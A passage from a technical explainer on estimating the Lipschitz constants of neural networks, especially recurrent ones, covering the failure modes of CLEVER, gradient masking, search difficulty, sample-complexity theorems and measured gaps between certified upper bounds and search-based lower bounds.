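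The theorem supports the method less than this suggests, because the batch maxima of a bounded quantity need not have a reverse Weibull distribution in the limit. For example, the gradient of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so if the batches are large enough, nearly all of them have the same maximum gradient norm.

Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically, and for nearly all images the test did not reject it. But such a test checks the distribution only where there are data, and the end point lies beyond them. Suppose the gradient norm is between 0 and 1 at almost every point but 10 at one point in a billion. There is then a 99.95% chance that none of the 512,000 samples includes the high value, in which case the fit will look good with an end point near 1.

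CLEVER's estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It exceeds every sampled norm, so no observed pair or Jacobian shows that the true constant is that large, and the true constant could also be higher. In the 2020 comparison with exact values, CLEVER was on average 37% too low for the digit networks and 28% too high for the networks trained on synthetic data. For the digit networks, it took about 60 times as long as plain gradient sampling, which was 42% too low.

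Attacks can also show that an estimate is too low. If an attack changes the prediction with a perturbation smaller than the estimated safe radius, the true constant must be larger than the estimate. In the 2018 experiments, this happened for up to 25% of the images with Inception-v3, a large image classifier, and for at most 4% with two others. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small.

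### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a counterexample in which the estimate can be wrong by any factor. Take a network g that is very sensitive to its input, and round the input before it reaches g:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

The function ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, h is a staircase with 255 steps per unit, so g(h(x)) is nearly the same as g(x). But the staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps. Random samples almost surely miss the jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero.

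CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps have a slope of 5 if they take up a fifth of each step, and a slope of a billion if they take up a billionth. At a billionth, with one input, 512,000 samples have only a 0.05% chance of hitting any ramp.

Plain Jacobian sampling also misses the ramps, but its result of zero is still a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Pairs of inputs several steps apart give a better bound, because their outputs differ even though the gradients at both points are zero.

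Ordinary activation functions can cause the same problem. The unit h_t = tanh(1000x_t) has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but its slope is below 0.00001 wherever |x_t| exceeds 0.01. Goodfellow adds that a computer may round such small slopes to exactly zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. A user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

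In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, compute gradients as if the staircase were the identity function. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier, rounding each colour value from 8 bits to 3. For the second most likely class, the average estimated safe radius was 0.10 with the rounding and 0.14 without it, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

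The fix works only if the user knows which layer hides the gradients and has a smooth replacement for it. Weng and colleagues accept this condition because they intend CLEVER for designers who know their own network. The substitute gradients are those of the network without the staircase, so they do not give an estimate of the Lipschitz constant of the network as built.

### Perturbation size and rounding

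A large perturbation averages the slope over a long distance, while a very small one makes the two outputs so similar that rounding errors dominate their difference. The function y = 1 + tanh(x) shows both effects. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The table compares two inputs at equal distances on either side of zero, with outputs in single precision (about seven decimal digits):

| Distance between inputs | Exact ratio | Possible rounding error in the ratio |
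|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | about 0.0000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9992 | about 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 1.0000 | about 0.0001 |
| 0.000001 | 1.0000 | about 0.1 |

In the last row, the computed ratio could be 1.1, which is not a valid lower bound. A search makes such errors more likely to matter because it keeps the largest value it finds. Recomputing the best pair in double precision reduces the possible error in the last row to less than a billionth. Adding d to u also involves rounding, so the denominator should be the size of v − u for the two sequences as stored, not the size of d.

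Jacobians avoid the subtraction, so they need no choice of perturbation size. Their entries still contain ordinary rounding errors.

### Input limits and restarts

A search for a local constant has to keep its sequences inside the region. Hamelbeck and Schiffer pass the inputs through a scaled tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and limit each entry of the perturbation to 0.001. The search can then change the variables inside the tanh freely, and gradients still pass through it.

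The ratio must use the squashed inputs, since the network receives these. If the program adds the perturbation after squashing, an input can reach 1.001, so the base sequence should stay between -0.999 and 0.999. Starting points should not be too close to the limits, because squashing slows the search there. When the variable inside the tanh is 3, the input is 0.995 and changes only 1% as fast as the variable.

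Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so its result depends on the number of restarts. For example, the slope of y = tanh(x) + 2 tanh(2x − 10) has a peak of about 1 near x = 0 and another of about 4 near x = 5. With small perturbations, a search that starts below about x = 3 ends at the lower peak. If starting points are drawn uniformly at random between −6 and 6, a quarter of them lead to the higher peak, and five restarts have a 24% chance of all missing it. If only 1% of starting points led to the higher peak, five restarts would miss it 95% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require 299 restarts.

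In practice nobody knows this percentage, so a published lower bound should come with the number of restarts, the number of steps in each and the spread of the results. If only one restart in 50 reached the best value, more restarts may well find a higher one. If all 50 agree, that is some evidence that the search has found the maximum, but they could still all have missed a narrow peak. Publishing the best pair of sequences lets anyone with the weights check the bound by running the network on each sequence.

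## Why are worst-case input sequences hard to find?

A search gives a lower bound close to the true Lipschitz constant only if it finds both a base sequence at which the network is very sensitive and a perturbation in the direction that the network amplifies most there. Random pairs of sequences meet these conditions only by chance. Backward passes find the direction, but the base sequence can remain hard to find even with derivatives.

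### Most directions have little effect

A random perturbation v of length 1 has d entries, where d is the number of inputs per step times the number of steps. The squared entries of v add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the products of different entries average to zero. The mean of ‖Jv‖² is therefore ‖J‖_F²/d, where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J.

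The squared Frobenius norm also equals the sum of the squared singular values. With p output numbers, the final-output Jacobian has at most p nonzero singular values, and none exceeds the spectral norm ‖J‖. So the root-mean-square gain of a random direction is

‖J‖_F / √d ≤ √(p/d) ‖J‖

For 3 inputs, 3 outputs and 100 steps, d is 300 and the right-hand side is one tenth of the worst gain. The typical gain reaches this tenth only if the network amplifies three perpendicular directions equally. *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm* (Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues, 2025) calls the ratio ‖J‖_F²/‖J‖² the stable rank. If the stable rank is 1, as it always is for a network with one output number, the typical gain is 1/√300 of the worst gain, or about 6%.

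Trying many random directions and keeping the best helps little. For a Jacobian of rank one and d = 300, the best of ten million random directions reaches about 0.30 of the worst-case gain, and the best of ten billion reaches 0.36.

A theorem by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, shows how quickly the odds worsen. Draw a point at random from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions, and place a plane at distance ε from the centre. The chance that the point lands beyond the plane is at most

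½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

If the Jacobian has rank one, a perturbation of size δ moves the output by at least 90% of the maximum possible only if it crosses a plane at distance 0.9δ from the original input. In n = 300 dimensions, a random perturbation of that size does this with probability at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, or twice that if the output may move in either direction.

Searching a random subspace is far more efficient than trying random directions one at a time. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that noise in one random direction must be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change a linear classifier's prediction. For the best direction in a random q-dimensional subspace, the factor is only about √(d/q), so its gain is about √(q/d) of the worst-case gain. With q = 27 and d = 300 that is 0.30, the same as the best of ten million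 random directions. Finding this direction takes 28 runs of the network, one for the base sequence and one for each dimension, because the response to small perturbations is nearly linear.

Using derivatives works even better. Naumov and colleagues point out that rank-one matrices are the worst case for random probing, yet power iteration solves them in a single step. For such a matrix, one forward pass with any random perturbation and one backward pass give the exact worst-case gain at that base sequence.

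Random probes can even give an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm, because the typical shortfall is known. According to *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, a 2026 survey, two Gaussian probes can bound any matrix's Frobenius norm from above with 99% reliability and the right order of magnitude. For the spectral norm, a formula from Naumov and colleagues implies that eight times the larger of two probe results is below the true norm at most 1% of the time. These probes have independent standard normal entries, so their length is about √d rather than 1. For a rank-one Jacobian, the resulting bound is typically about eight times too high. The bound also applies only to the Jacobian at the chosen base sequence, so it cannot bound the Lipschitz constant.

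Sutton and colleagues (2023) compared random and gradient-based perturbations on image classifiers. For pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs per image, a gradient attack changed the prediction for about 90% of test images. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. When the random perturbations were up to twice as large as the attack's, at least one changed the prediction for 0.17% of the images. At five times the size the share was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%.

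The last figure is much higher than the theorem allows for a flat boundary. With n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, 2,000 random perturbations should succeed for at most 0.02% of images. So the boundaries must have been curved, or the attack had not found the smallest perturbation. The flat model works well for the small perturbations used to estimate a Lipschitz constant, but not for large ones.

### How forgetting dilutes random noise

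In a network that forgets early inputs, only the last k steps have much influence on the final output. Random noise spreads its squared norm evenly over all N steps, so only a fraction k/N of it falls on those last k steps. As the sequence gets longer, the measured ratio of output change to input change falls roughly as √(k/N), although the true Lipschitz constant levels off.

The linear scalar network with factor 0.9 isolates this effect, because its Jacobian is the same at every base sequence. About 90% of the Jacobian's squared norm comes from the last 11 steps. With h_0 fixed, random perturbations give these values for the final output:

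| Horizon N | True constant | Root-mean-square ratio | Best of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.68 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the network becomes less sensitive over long sequences.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer found the same pattern in trained networks, where random sampling fell further behind gradient search as the horizon grew. They attribute this to the growing input space, in which worst-case sequences become rarer. Dilution alone would have a similar effect, since it appears even in a linear network, where every base sequence is equally good. The worst pairs their gradient search found over 100 steps also fit dilution, since the two sequences in each pair were identical until near the end.

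The simplest remedy is to perturb only the last few steps. In the scalar network at N = 100, perturbing only the last 11 steps raises the largest of ten million ratios from 1.15 to about 2.1. This method gives a poor estimate if the network has a long memory, because it leaves the early inputs unchanged.

For the whole-sequence constant, a longer horizon does not weaken the effect of random noise in this way, since every input has outputs soon after it. Even so, in the same network at N = 100, the root-mean-square ratio for random noise is about 2.2, well below the true constant of 9.65. The gap arises because random pushes largely cancel, while the worst perturbation pushes in the same direction at almost every step.

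### Many slopes must be steep at once

For a nonlinear network, the effect of an input change also depends on the base sequence. A change in an early input must pass through every later step to reach the output, and one step with a slope near zero can almost erase it.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a large amplification that needs many tanh slopes to be steep at once. Suppose it needs 50 slopes above 0.5, for example those of 5 units at each of 10 steps. If the values entering tanh are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2.3, each slope is that steep with probability 0.3. If the slopes were also independent, all 50 would be steep with probability 0.3⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. The best of ten million random sequences would have about 33 steep slopes. If the signal has to pass through all 50 in turn and each of the other 17 halves it, those 17 together make it about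 130,000 times smaller.

The slopes in a real network depend on one another because each state depends on the one before. This can make it much more likely that all the slopes are near their maximum at once. In a tanh network without biases, for example, an all-zero input sequence sets every slope to its maximum of 1 if h_0 is zero.

One network allows a calculation without assuming independence. Take

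h_t = tanh(v_t), v_t = 2h_{t−1} + x_t, y_t = h_t, h_0 = 0

with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The Jacobian's norm is largest at the zero sequence. At 20 steps this maximum, the final-output constant, is about 605,000.

To see how rare such sensitivity is, describe each sequence by the values v_t instead of the inputs x_t. Each v_t is x_t plus a number that depends only on earlier inputs, so this change of variables shifts regions without changing their volume. Near zero, the slope of tanh is close to e^(−v²). The product of all the slopes therefore stays above one half roughly when

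v_1² + v_2² + … + v_N² ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.69

This is a ball of radius 0.83, and the allowed inputs fill a cube with sides of length 2. The ball takes up roughly a billionth of the cube's volume for 20 steps, and about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ of it for 100 steps.

In this example, trying the zero sequence finds the maximum immediately. Networks with biases, or with many more units than inputs, may have no such obvious candidate. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's estimates barely fell when they restricted the inputs to between −1 and 1, which they take as a sign that the most sensitive inputs lie in that range. If so, much of random sampling's shortfall in their networks may come from missing the worst perturbation direction.

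Extrapolating from sampled slopes does not avoid the problem. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) computes the slopes between pairs of recorded data points, estimates their probability distribution, and takes its upper end as the Lipschitz constant. The method has to assume that the convex hull of the data includes a region where the function is steepest. For 1.5 sin(q), this holds if the hull contains zero. In 300 dimensions, the hull can contain the steepest region even though no recorded sequence comes near it, and then no sampled slope reflects the steepness.

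### Why gradient search fails

Gradient ascent adjusts the base sequence to raise the ratio, so it does not depend on 50 slopes being steep by chance. It can still fail in several ways.

A search for the worst-case input sequence can fail by stopping at a local maximum, and there can be many of these when the sequence is long. In the earlier example with one input, the slope had a low peak and a high one, and a quarter of the starting points led to the high one. If a network's sensitivity were the product of ten such slopes, each depending on the input at a different step, it would have 1,024 local maxima, and only about one starting point in a million would lead to the highest.

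Vanishing gradients also make worst-case sequences hard to find. In the network above, if every input is 0.5, the state settles at 0.986, where the slope of tanh is 0.028. Each step then multiplies the effect of an older input by 0.056, so after ten steps only 3 × 10⁻¹³ of it is left. Because the gradients for early inputs are almost zero, the search starts by adjusting the last few inputs. It can make progress on the early ones only after moving the later steps to where tanh is steeper, working backwards through the sequence.

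The Jacobian's norm has a sharp peak at the zero sequence, where a change in x_1 doubles at every step. Moving x_1 from 0 to 0.0001 makes the state grow until the activation is nearly flat in the last few steps, and the norm falls from 605,000 to about 0.5. The peak's curvature is about 370 billion times as large in x_1 as in x_20, so a single step size either overshoots in x_1 or hardly moves x_20.

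Some of this narrowness is unavoidable, because a network with bounded outputs can be extremely sensitive to an input only over a narrow range of that input. For example, an output that always lies between −1 and 1 cannot rise with a slope of 500,000 over an interval longer than 0.000004. In a contracting network, the effects of early inputs fade, so repeated doubling of this kind cannot occur.

For this network, the gradient of the Jacobian's norm vanishes only at the zero sequence, so the search cannot stop at a lower peak. The search is hard only because of the choice of variables. If it adjusts the values v_t instead and computes the inputs from x_t = v_t − 2h_{t−1}, the peak has about the same width in every direction. The same substitution works for any basic recurrent network whose W_x has full row rank, as long as the resulting inputs stay within their limits.

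ReLU networks have a different problem. The Jacobian is constant within each linear piece, so its norm has zero gradient almost everywhere and gradient ascent on the norm never moves. Consider the function

y = x + 10 ReLU(x − 3) − 10 ReLU(x − 3.1)

A ReLU network with one input x can have slope 11 between x = 3 and x = 3.1 and slope 1 everywhere else. At x = 1, the Jacobian is 1 and its derivatives are zero, so a gradient-based search starting there has no information about the steeper piece. Comparing the outputs at two inputs far enough apart can reveal it, because one of the inputs may lie beyond 3. The search can also replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. The pair it finds still gives a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant if we compute the ratio of output distance to input distance on the original network.

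In work on adversarial attacks, these failures are forms of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help find a harmful perturbation even though one exists. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that researchers who suspect masking usually have to design a stronger attack for that network, which takes time and is often not straightforward. It proposes measuring the degree of masking rather than treating it as present or absent.

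Weng and colleagues argue that their sampling method, CLEVER, is likely to escape masked regions because it evaluates gradients at many random points around an image. They also use the scores before the final sigmoid to avoid a flat output function. The sampling argument holds if the flat region is small. Using the scores before the sigmoid does not help when a recurrent network's flat activations are inside the recurrence, since every path from an early input to the output passes through them.

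### A network with a combination lock

Goodfellow's staircase hides its steep parts in narrow ramps. A recurrent network can hide them behind an exact sequence of inputs instead. Take six ReLU units, one input per step between −1 and 1, and a secret code of six signs, such as +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1. Write s_i for the i-th sign, and let

h_t[1] = ReLU(10 s_1 x_t − 9)

h_t[i] = ReLU(10 s_i x_t + 10 h_{t−1}[i−1] − 19) for i = 2 to 6

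y_t = h_t[6], with h_0 = 0

Each unit turns on only if the previous unit was close to 1 one step earlier and the current input is close to the sign the code specifies. If the inputs match the code exactly, the units reach 1 one after another and the output at step 6 is 1, but if the first input is off by a millionth, the output is 0.

The Jacobian just inside the sensitive region has entries of size 1,000,000, 100,000 and so on down to 10, so the final-output constant at six steps is about 1,005,000. The sensitive region fills only 2 × 10⁻²⁶ of the cube of allowed sequences. The methods from the previous sections give the following results:

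| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten million random pairs | 0 |
| Jacobians at ten million random sequences | 0 |
| Gradient ascent from random starts | 0 |
| True constant | 1,005,000 |
| RNN-SDP | 1,005,000 |
| Product of weight norms | 2,460,000 |

The zeros are practically certain, because the chance that even one of ten million sequences lands in the sensitive region is about 10⁻¹⁹. Gradient ascent fails because the last unit is off at the starting point, so the output is constant nearby and the gradient is zero. Restarts do not help, since they start in the same flat region. These problems arise even though the network is stable and each input stops affecting it after six steps.

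Neither upper bound depends on how likely random inputs are to produce the steep slopes, which is an advantage here. The semidefinite bound is exact because some input sequence turns on all six units one after another.

Anyone who knows the weights can also find the code. One way is to give every unit a small positive slope when it is off, in the backward pass only, and to maximise the output instead of the ratio. The modified gradient has the sign s_i at step i, so each input moves towards its code value until it reaches the limit of −1 or 1. The Jacobian at the resulting sequence gives the true constant. This method works because all the weights between units are positive. With weights of both signs, the modified gradient could point the wrong way.

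Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such locks. The example shows only that agreement between several searches is weak evidence that they have found the worst case, because they can all fail for the same reason.

### How many runs does a black-box estimate need?

A black-box method runs the network on chosen inputs and sees only the outputs. For such methods, the difficulty is a matter of theorems.

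Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove that the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The full statement appears in a doctoral thesis, Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*. It concerns functions with one output on a cube with d sides of length M, whose second derivatives are at most K in absolute value. An algorithm that estimates the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of every such function to within ε needs at least

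n ≥ (MK / 20ε)^d

evaluations, even if it chooses each input in light of all earlier results.

For inputs between −1 and 1 and K = 1, MK/20 is 0.1. With d = 300, a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, evaluations. At a tolerance of 0.1 the formula requires only one, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound for rough estimates. K can be very large in a network that amplifies strongly, and then even a tolerance well above 0.1 requires an enormous number of evaluations.

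This requirement cannot be lowered by more than a constant factor. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm whose sample count grows at the same rate. It splits the cube into small cells, fits a plane to the samples in each cell and returns the steepest gradient. Seeing gradients as well as outputs would not help much, because we can approximate a gradient as closely as we like from d + 1 nearby evaluations. Gradients therefore reduce the requirement by a factor of only about d + 1, which is about 300 here.

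Searching for a base sequence also means maximising an unknown function, the Jacobian's norm. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) proves that a black-box method finds the maximum of every Lipschitz function in the limit only if its samples eventually fill the whole input space. For functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the worst-case error after n evaluations in d dimensions shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), so halving it in 300 dimensions takes 2³⁰⁰ times as many evaluations. The proof of this limit uses functions that are almost constant except for a narrow spike, and Malherbe and Vayatis consider such functions of little practical interest. Their algorithm converges much faster on functions that decrease steadily away from their maximum.

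A related theorem in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain* (Sharf, 2020) shows that estimating the gain of an unknown nonlinear dynamical system takes about as much data as modeling the whole system. If N experiments are enough to find an upper estimate of the gain that is at most ε too high, then N experiments are also enough to build a model whose error is at most 4ε times the size of the input. This holds when ε is below half the system's Lipschitz constant L. For inputs from a d-dimensional set, both tasks take a number of experiments that grows as (L/ε)^d.

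The proof compares two systems that an algorithm cannot tell apart by testing. The first always outputs zero. The second outputs L times the distance from its input to the nearest tested input, so it also outputs zero on every test. The algorithm must therefore report the same gain for both. If some input is far enough from all the tested ones, the reported gain is wrong by more than ε for one of the systems. The theorem is about the plain gain rather than the incremental one, and it assumes that the user already knows L, which limits how steeply the output can change. Without such a limit, the second system's output could rise arbitrarily steeply between tested inputs.

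These theorems cover very broad classes of functions, and a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent all of them. A basic recurrent network with 3 inputs, 32 units and 3 outputs has 1,251 weights and biases, far too few to describe an arbitrary arrangement of bumps in 300 dimensions. But the combination lock shows that even small networks can be hard for black-box methods. With n units there are 2^n possible codes, and no input sequence opens more than one lock. A method that only runs the network therefore needs at least 2^n runs to rule out every lock, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units.

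Anyone who knows the weights can compute the product of their norms in a fraction of a second, which is enough to show that the lock network may be extremely sensitive. The semidefinite bound also requires no sampled inputs. But finding the worst base sequence can still take exponential time, because computing the Lipschitz constant from known weights is NP-hard.

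## How far apart are the lower and upper bounds in trained networks?

The most direct comparison comes from 100 small tanh networks that Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained in 2025. On average, the certified upper bound was less than 1% above the best lower bound at a one-step horizon and about 30% above it at long horizons. Most other measurements are of a different constant, in networks with a built-in bound.

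### The three-tank experiment

The networks learned to predict the water levels in a simulated row of three tanks. Each tank has its own inflow and drains into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. The network receives the three inflows at every step and predicts the three levels. Hamelbeck and Schiffer simulated 1,000 sequences of 100 one-second steps and used 700 of them for training. The training error excluded the first 25 steps of each sequence, so that the effect of the network's initial state could fade. A training penalty brought the spectral norm of W_h below 1 in every network.

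They then bounded the Lipschitz constant of every network's final output for horizons from 1 to 100, counting h_0 as part of the input. The upper bound came from RNN-SDP, their semidefinite program. One lower bound came from ten million random pairs of inputs, and another came from gradient ascent with five random starts.

All the average bounds fall at first as the horizon grows and the effect of an error in h_0 fades. The gradient search results level off after about ten steps, and the certified bounds slightly earlier. This fits the worst pair of sequences found over 100 steps, which differ only near the end. Hamelbeck and Schiffer measure the gap from the gradient search because random sampling gives increasingly weaker lower bounds than the search as the horizon grows.

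Narrowing the slopes gave an average gain of 1.1%, which varied little with the horizon. The gain was 0.8% for horizons up to 10, 1.2% between 10 and 50, and 1.3% beyond 50. Hamelbeck and Schiffer consider this too small to justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

The average bound is highest at the shortest horizons, where it is nearly exact. The bound for a whole run is the largest over all horizons, so it should be nearly exact too. If h_0 were fixed, the largest value would come from the long horizons, where the gap is 30%.

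### Is the proof loose or the search incomplete?

The true constant lies between the search result and the certified bound, so the search result is at most 23% too low and the certified bound at most 30% too high. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think the gap probably comes from approximations in the bound that build up from step to step, rather than from insufficient search.

The close agreement at horizon 1 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The input to the activation function at the first step is W_h h_0 + W_x x_1 + b. If W_h is invertible, as trained matrices nearly always are, a suitable h_0 can produce any combination of positive slopes. RNN-SDP assumes the slopes can vary freely, which is true at horizon 1, so the small gap there does not test that assumption.

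At each step after the first, only the three inflows can be chosen freely. A network with more than three units then cannot reach every combination of slopes, but the RNN-SDP bound still covers them all. This would explain why the bound became looser as the horizon grew.

An incomplete search would also produce a gap that starts near zero, widens and then settles. At horizon 1, the search adjusts three inflows, h_0, and a perturbation of each. At horizon 100, it adjusts 300 inflows and their perturbations, still from only five starting points. The search should stop getting harder once the horizon exceeds the network's memory, because earlier inflows barely affect the output.

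The upper bound could still be loose even though narrowing the slope ranges lowers it only slightly. Interval arithmetic treats the slopes as independent, so it cannot rule out every unit having a slope of 1 at once, even if no single input produces this.

Running more restarts would be a quick check on how much of the gap comes from the search. If 500 starts raised the lower bound by 10%, the search would account for about a third of the gap. Even if the bound did not rise, the search could still be missing a narrow peak.

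A better test would use networks whose constant is known. One way to build them is to make all the weights non-negative and set the bias to b = −W_x c, where c is an input vector that is not given to the search. If h_0 is zero and every input equals c, every value entering tanh is zero and all slopes are 1. No other sequence can give a larger Jacobian, because smaller slopes can only shrink its entries. The constant is then the Jacobian norm of the linear network with the same weights, which is easy to compute. With one unit, for example, the network h_t = tanh(0.9h_{t−1} + x_t − 0.5) is most sensitive when h_0 is zero and every input is 0.5. If gradient ascent finds a value below the known constant, the whole gap comes from the search, although trained networks may be harder or easier to search.

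Measuring how loose the RNN-SDP bound is requires networks with weights of both signs. One could train small ReLU networks on the tank data and compute their exact Lipschitz constants by branch and bound. A network with five units, run for ten steps, unrolls to 50 units, fewer than the 90 in the largest network that Bhowmick and colleagues solved. But the unrolled network has more inputs than theirs, so the computation could still take much longer.

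### What the experiment leaves out

Hamelbeck and Schiffer do not state how many hidden units their networks have, and the number affects what could explain the gap. With three units or fewer, the inflows could normally produce any combination of slopes at every step, so unreachable slopes could explain none of the 30% gap. It would have to come from the search or from the smaller loss that the program's multipliers cause.

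The experiment also does not compare its certified bounds with the product of weight norms, so it does not show how much the semidefinite program improves on a formula that takes almost no computation. The improvement depends on how close the spectral norm of W_h is to 1. If it is 0.99 and the other norms are 1, the product formula rises from 3.2 at ten steps to 6.6 at a hundred, while the certified bounds in the experiment stay level. If it is 0.5, the product formula also levels off within a few steps, at about 1.15. The training penalty does little to push norms far below 1, which suggests values close to 1, but the paper reports only that they are below 1.

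The 30% is also a gap between averages. The gaps for individual networks may have ranged from 5% to 100% across the 100 networks, and a user certifying a single network needs to know how much they vary.

All the networks had a spectral norm below 1, which limits how much looseness can build up over time. Without that limit, RNN-SDP can fail badly, as it does for the disguised linear network. The experiment also included no LSTMs or GRUs. The 30% figure is therefore evidence about stable tanh networks on one simple task, and the gap could be very different elsewhere.

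### Equilibrium networks on aircraft vibration data

Earlier evidence comes from the recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) of Revay and colleagues, whose weights guarantee a gain chosen before training. In their 2021 experiments, the networks learned to predict vibrations in an F-16 fighter jet on the ground. A shaker mounted on a wing produced the vibrations, and three accelerometers measured them. Gradient ascent on pairs of input sequences then gave a lower bound on each network's whole-sequence constant, which the table lists as the observed gain. The test error is the size of the prediction error as a percentage of the size of the measured signal. These are the results for the acyclic version:

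| Guaranteed gain | Observed gain | Excess of guarantee over observed gain | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 14% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 14% | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 9% | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 34% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 65% | 17.2% |
| None chosen | 91.0 | – | 16.2% |

The first three rows show that a certified bound can be close to the true constant even in a network with about 118,000 parameters. The general version of the network gave similar results, with an observed gain of 9.1 against a guaranteed upper bound of 10.

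Training probably explains much of this closeness. Without a prescribed gain, the network reached an observed gain of 91, so a limit of 10 or 20 keeps the gain well below the level that fits the data best, and training raises it close to the limit. With a limit of 100, the network's true gain may have stayed below the limit, which could account for the 65% gap in that row. Solving the matrix inequality again for the trained weights, with the gain as an unknown, could show how much of the gap this explains.

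Lower sensitivity reduced accuracy, and most of the loss came at the strictest limits. Lowering the guaranteed limit on sensitivity from 100 to 40 raised the test error by 2.9 percentage points, and lowering it from 40 to 10 added another 9.9 points.

Revay and colleagues also trained a basic recurrent network and an LSTM of about the same size. They report that RENs typically had about 10% of the basic network's sensitivity on the F-16 data. On a second benchmark, predicting a voltage, they had about 1%.

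In one test on the F-16 data, four models amplified a total input change of less than 0.05 by factors of 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. The figure's caption does not match these values to models, but the text describes the basic network and the LSTM as the very sensitive ones. The 980 probably belongs to the basic network, since the REN's 91 is about a tenth of it, which would leave 290 for the LSTM. Neither model has a certified upper bound, so their true constants could be much higher. The RENs with loose limits had slightly lower test errors than the LSTM, so the LSTM's extra sensitivity did not make it more accurate.

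The gains in the table are whole-sequence constants for runs that start from the same state. The 30% from the tank experiment is for the final-output constant, with h_0 counted as an input, so the gaps in the table can't be compared with it.

The gap for the RENs also depends on the length of the search sequences. In the scalar linear network with factor 0.9, the exact whole-sequence constant over all horizons is 10. A perfect search would find 9.65 over 100 steps but only 4.74 over ten, so a guarantee of 10 would appear 4% too high in the first case and 111% too high in the second.

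### Measurements since 2025

In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) built a guaranteed bound into state-space models, where the recurrence is linear and the activation function acts only on each layer's output. They set the bound to 1 and used gradient search to look for the largest Jacobian norm over sequences of 32 steps. The largest norms it found were between 0.996 and 1.000 for every model size, from one to eight layers. But the search adjusted the weights as well as the inputs, so the result shows that some models of this kind nearly reach the bound, but not whether trained ones do.

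In a second experiment, Yoshino and colleagues trained two-layer models to imitate a system whose constant is known:

s_t = α s_{t−1} + u_t, y_t = tanh(s_t), s_0 = 0

The system is most sensitive when all inputs are zero, where it behaves like the scalar linear network from the first section. The guaranteed bound was 10 in every case, and the estimates come from the largest singular value of the trained model's Jacobian:

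| α | Whole-sequence constant of the system, 100 steps | Estimate for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.65 | 6.0 |

For α = 0.1, the guaranteed bound of 10 is nine times the estimate. The model is trained to reproduce a system that requires a Lipschitz constant of only 1.11, so this gap does not mean the proof is loose. A bound computed from the trained weights might be far below 10.

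The last row is harder to interpret because the model's estimated constant is well below the system's, even though its mean squared error was only 0.3% of the signal's mean square. The model may be less sensitive than the system near the zero sequence, which random training inputs rarely resemble. Alternatively, the Jacobians may come from sequences where the model is not most sensitive. Applying the same estimate to the system would help distinguish between these explanations, because the system's true constant is known.

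In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) repeated the F-16 experiment with a successor to the REN that replaces the equilibrium layer with a feed-forward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The new model ran 22 times as fast on this task but fitted the data slightly less well. All the models compared were contracting, but none had a prescribed gain. Barbara and colleagues leave Lipschitz-bounded models to future work, so there are no newer gains to compare with those from 2021.

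*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports certified radii for gated networks (GRUs and LSTMs) trained on text. It uses zonotopes, sets that record how the entries of the state depend on one another, which ordinary intervals ignore. The median certified radius for the GRU at a distance of 1,024 steps was zero with a small computing budget and 0.0056 with a budget 64 times as large, which took about ten times as long to run. Both calculations used the same network, so the radius of zero came entirely from a loose proof. The result shows how much a bound for a gated network can depend on the method, although a certified radius does not give a Lipschitz constant.

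### Does the worst case matter for typical inputs?

A Lipschitz constant can overstate the effect of ordinary noise. In the tank networks, it overstates the effect of small random noise in the inflows over 100 steps by a factor of at least ten.

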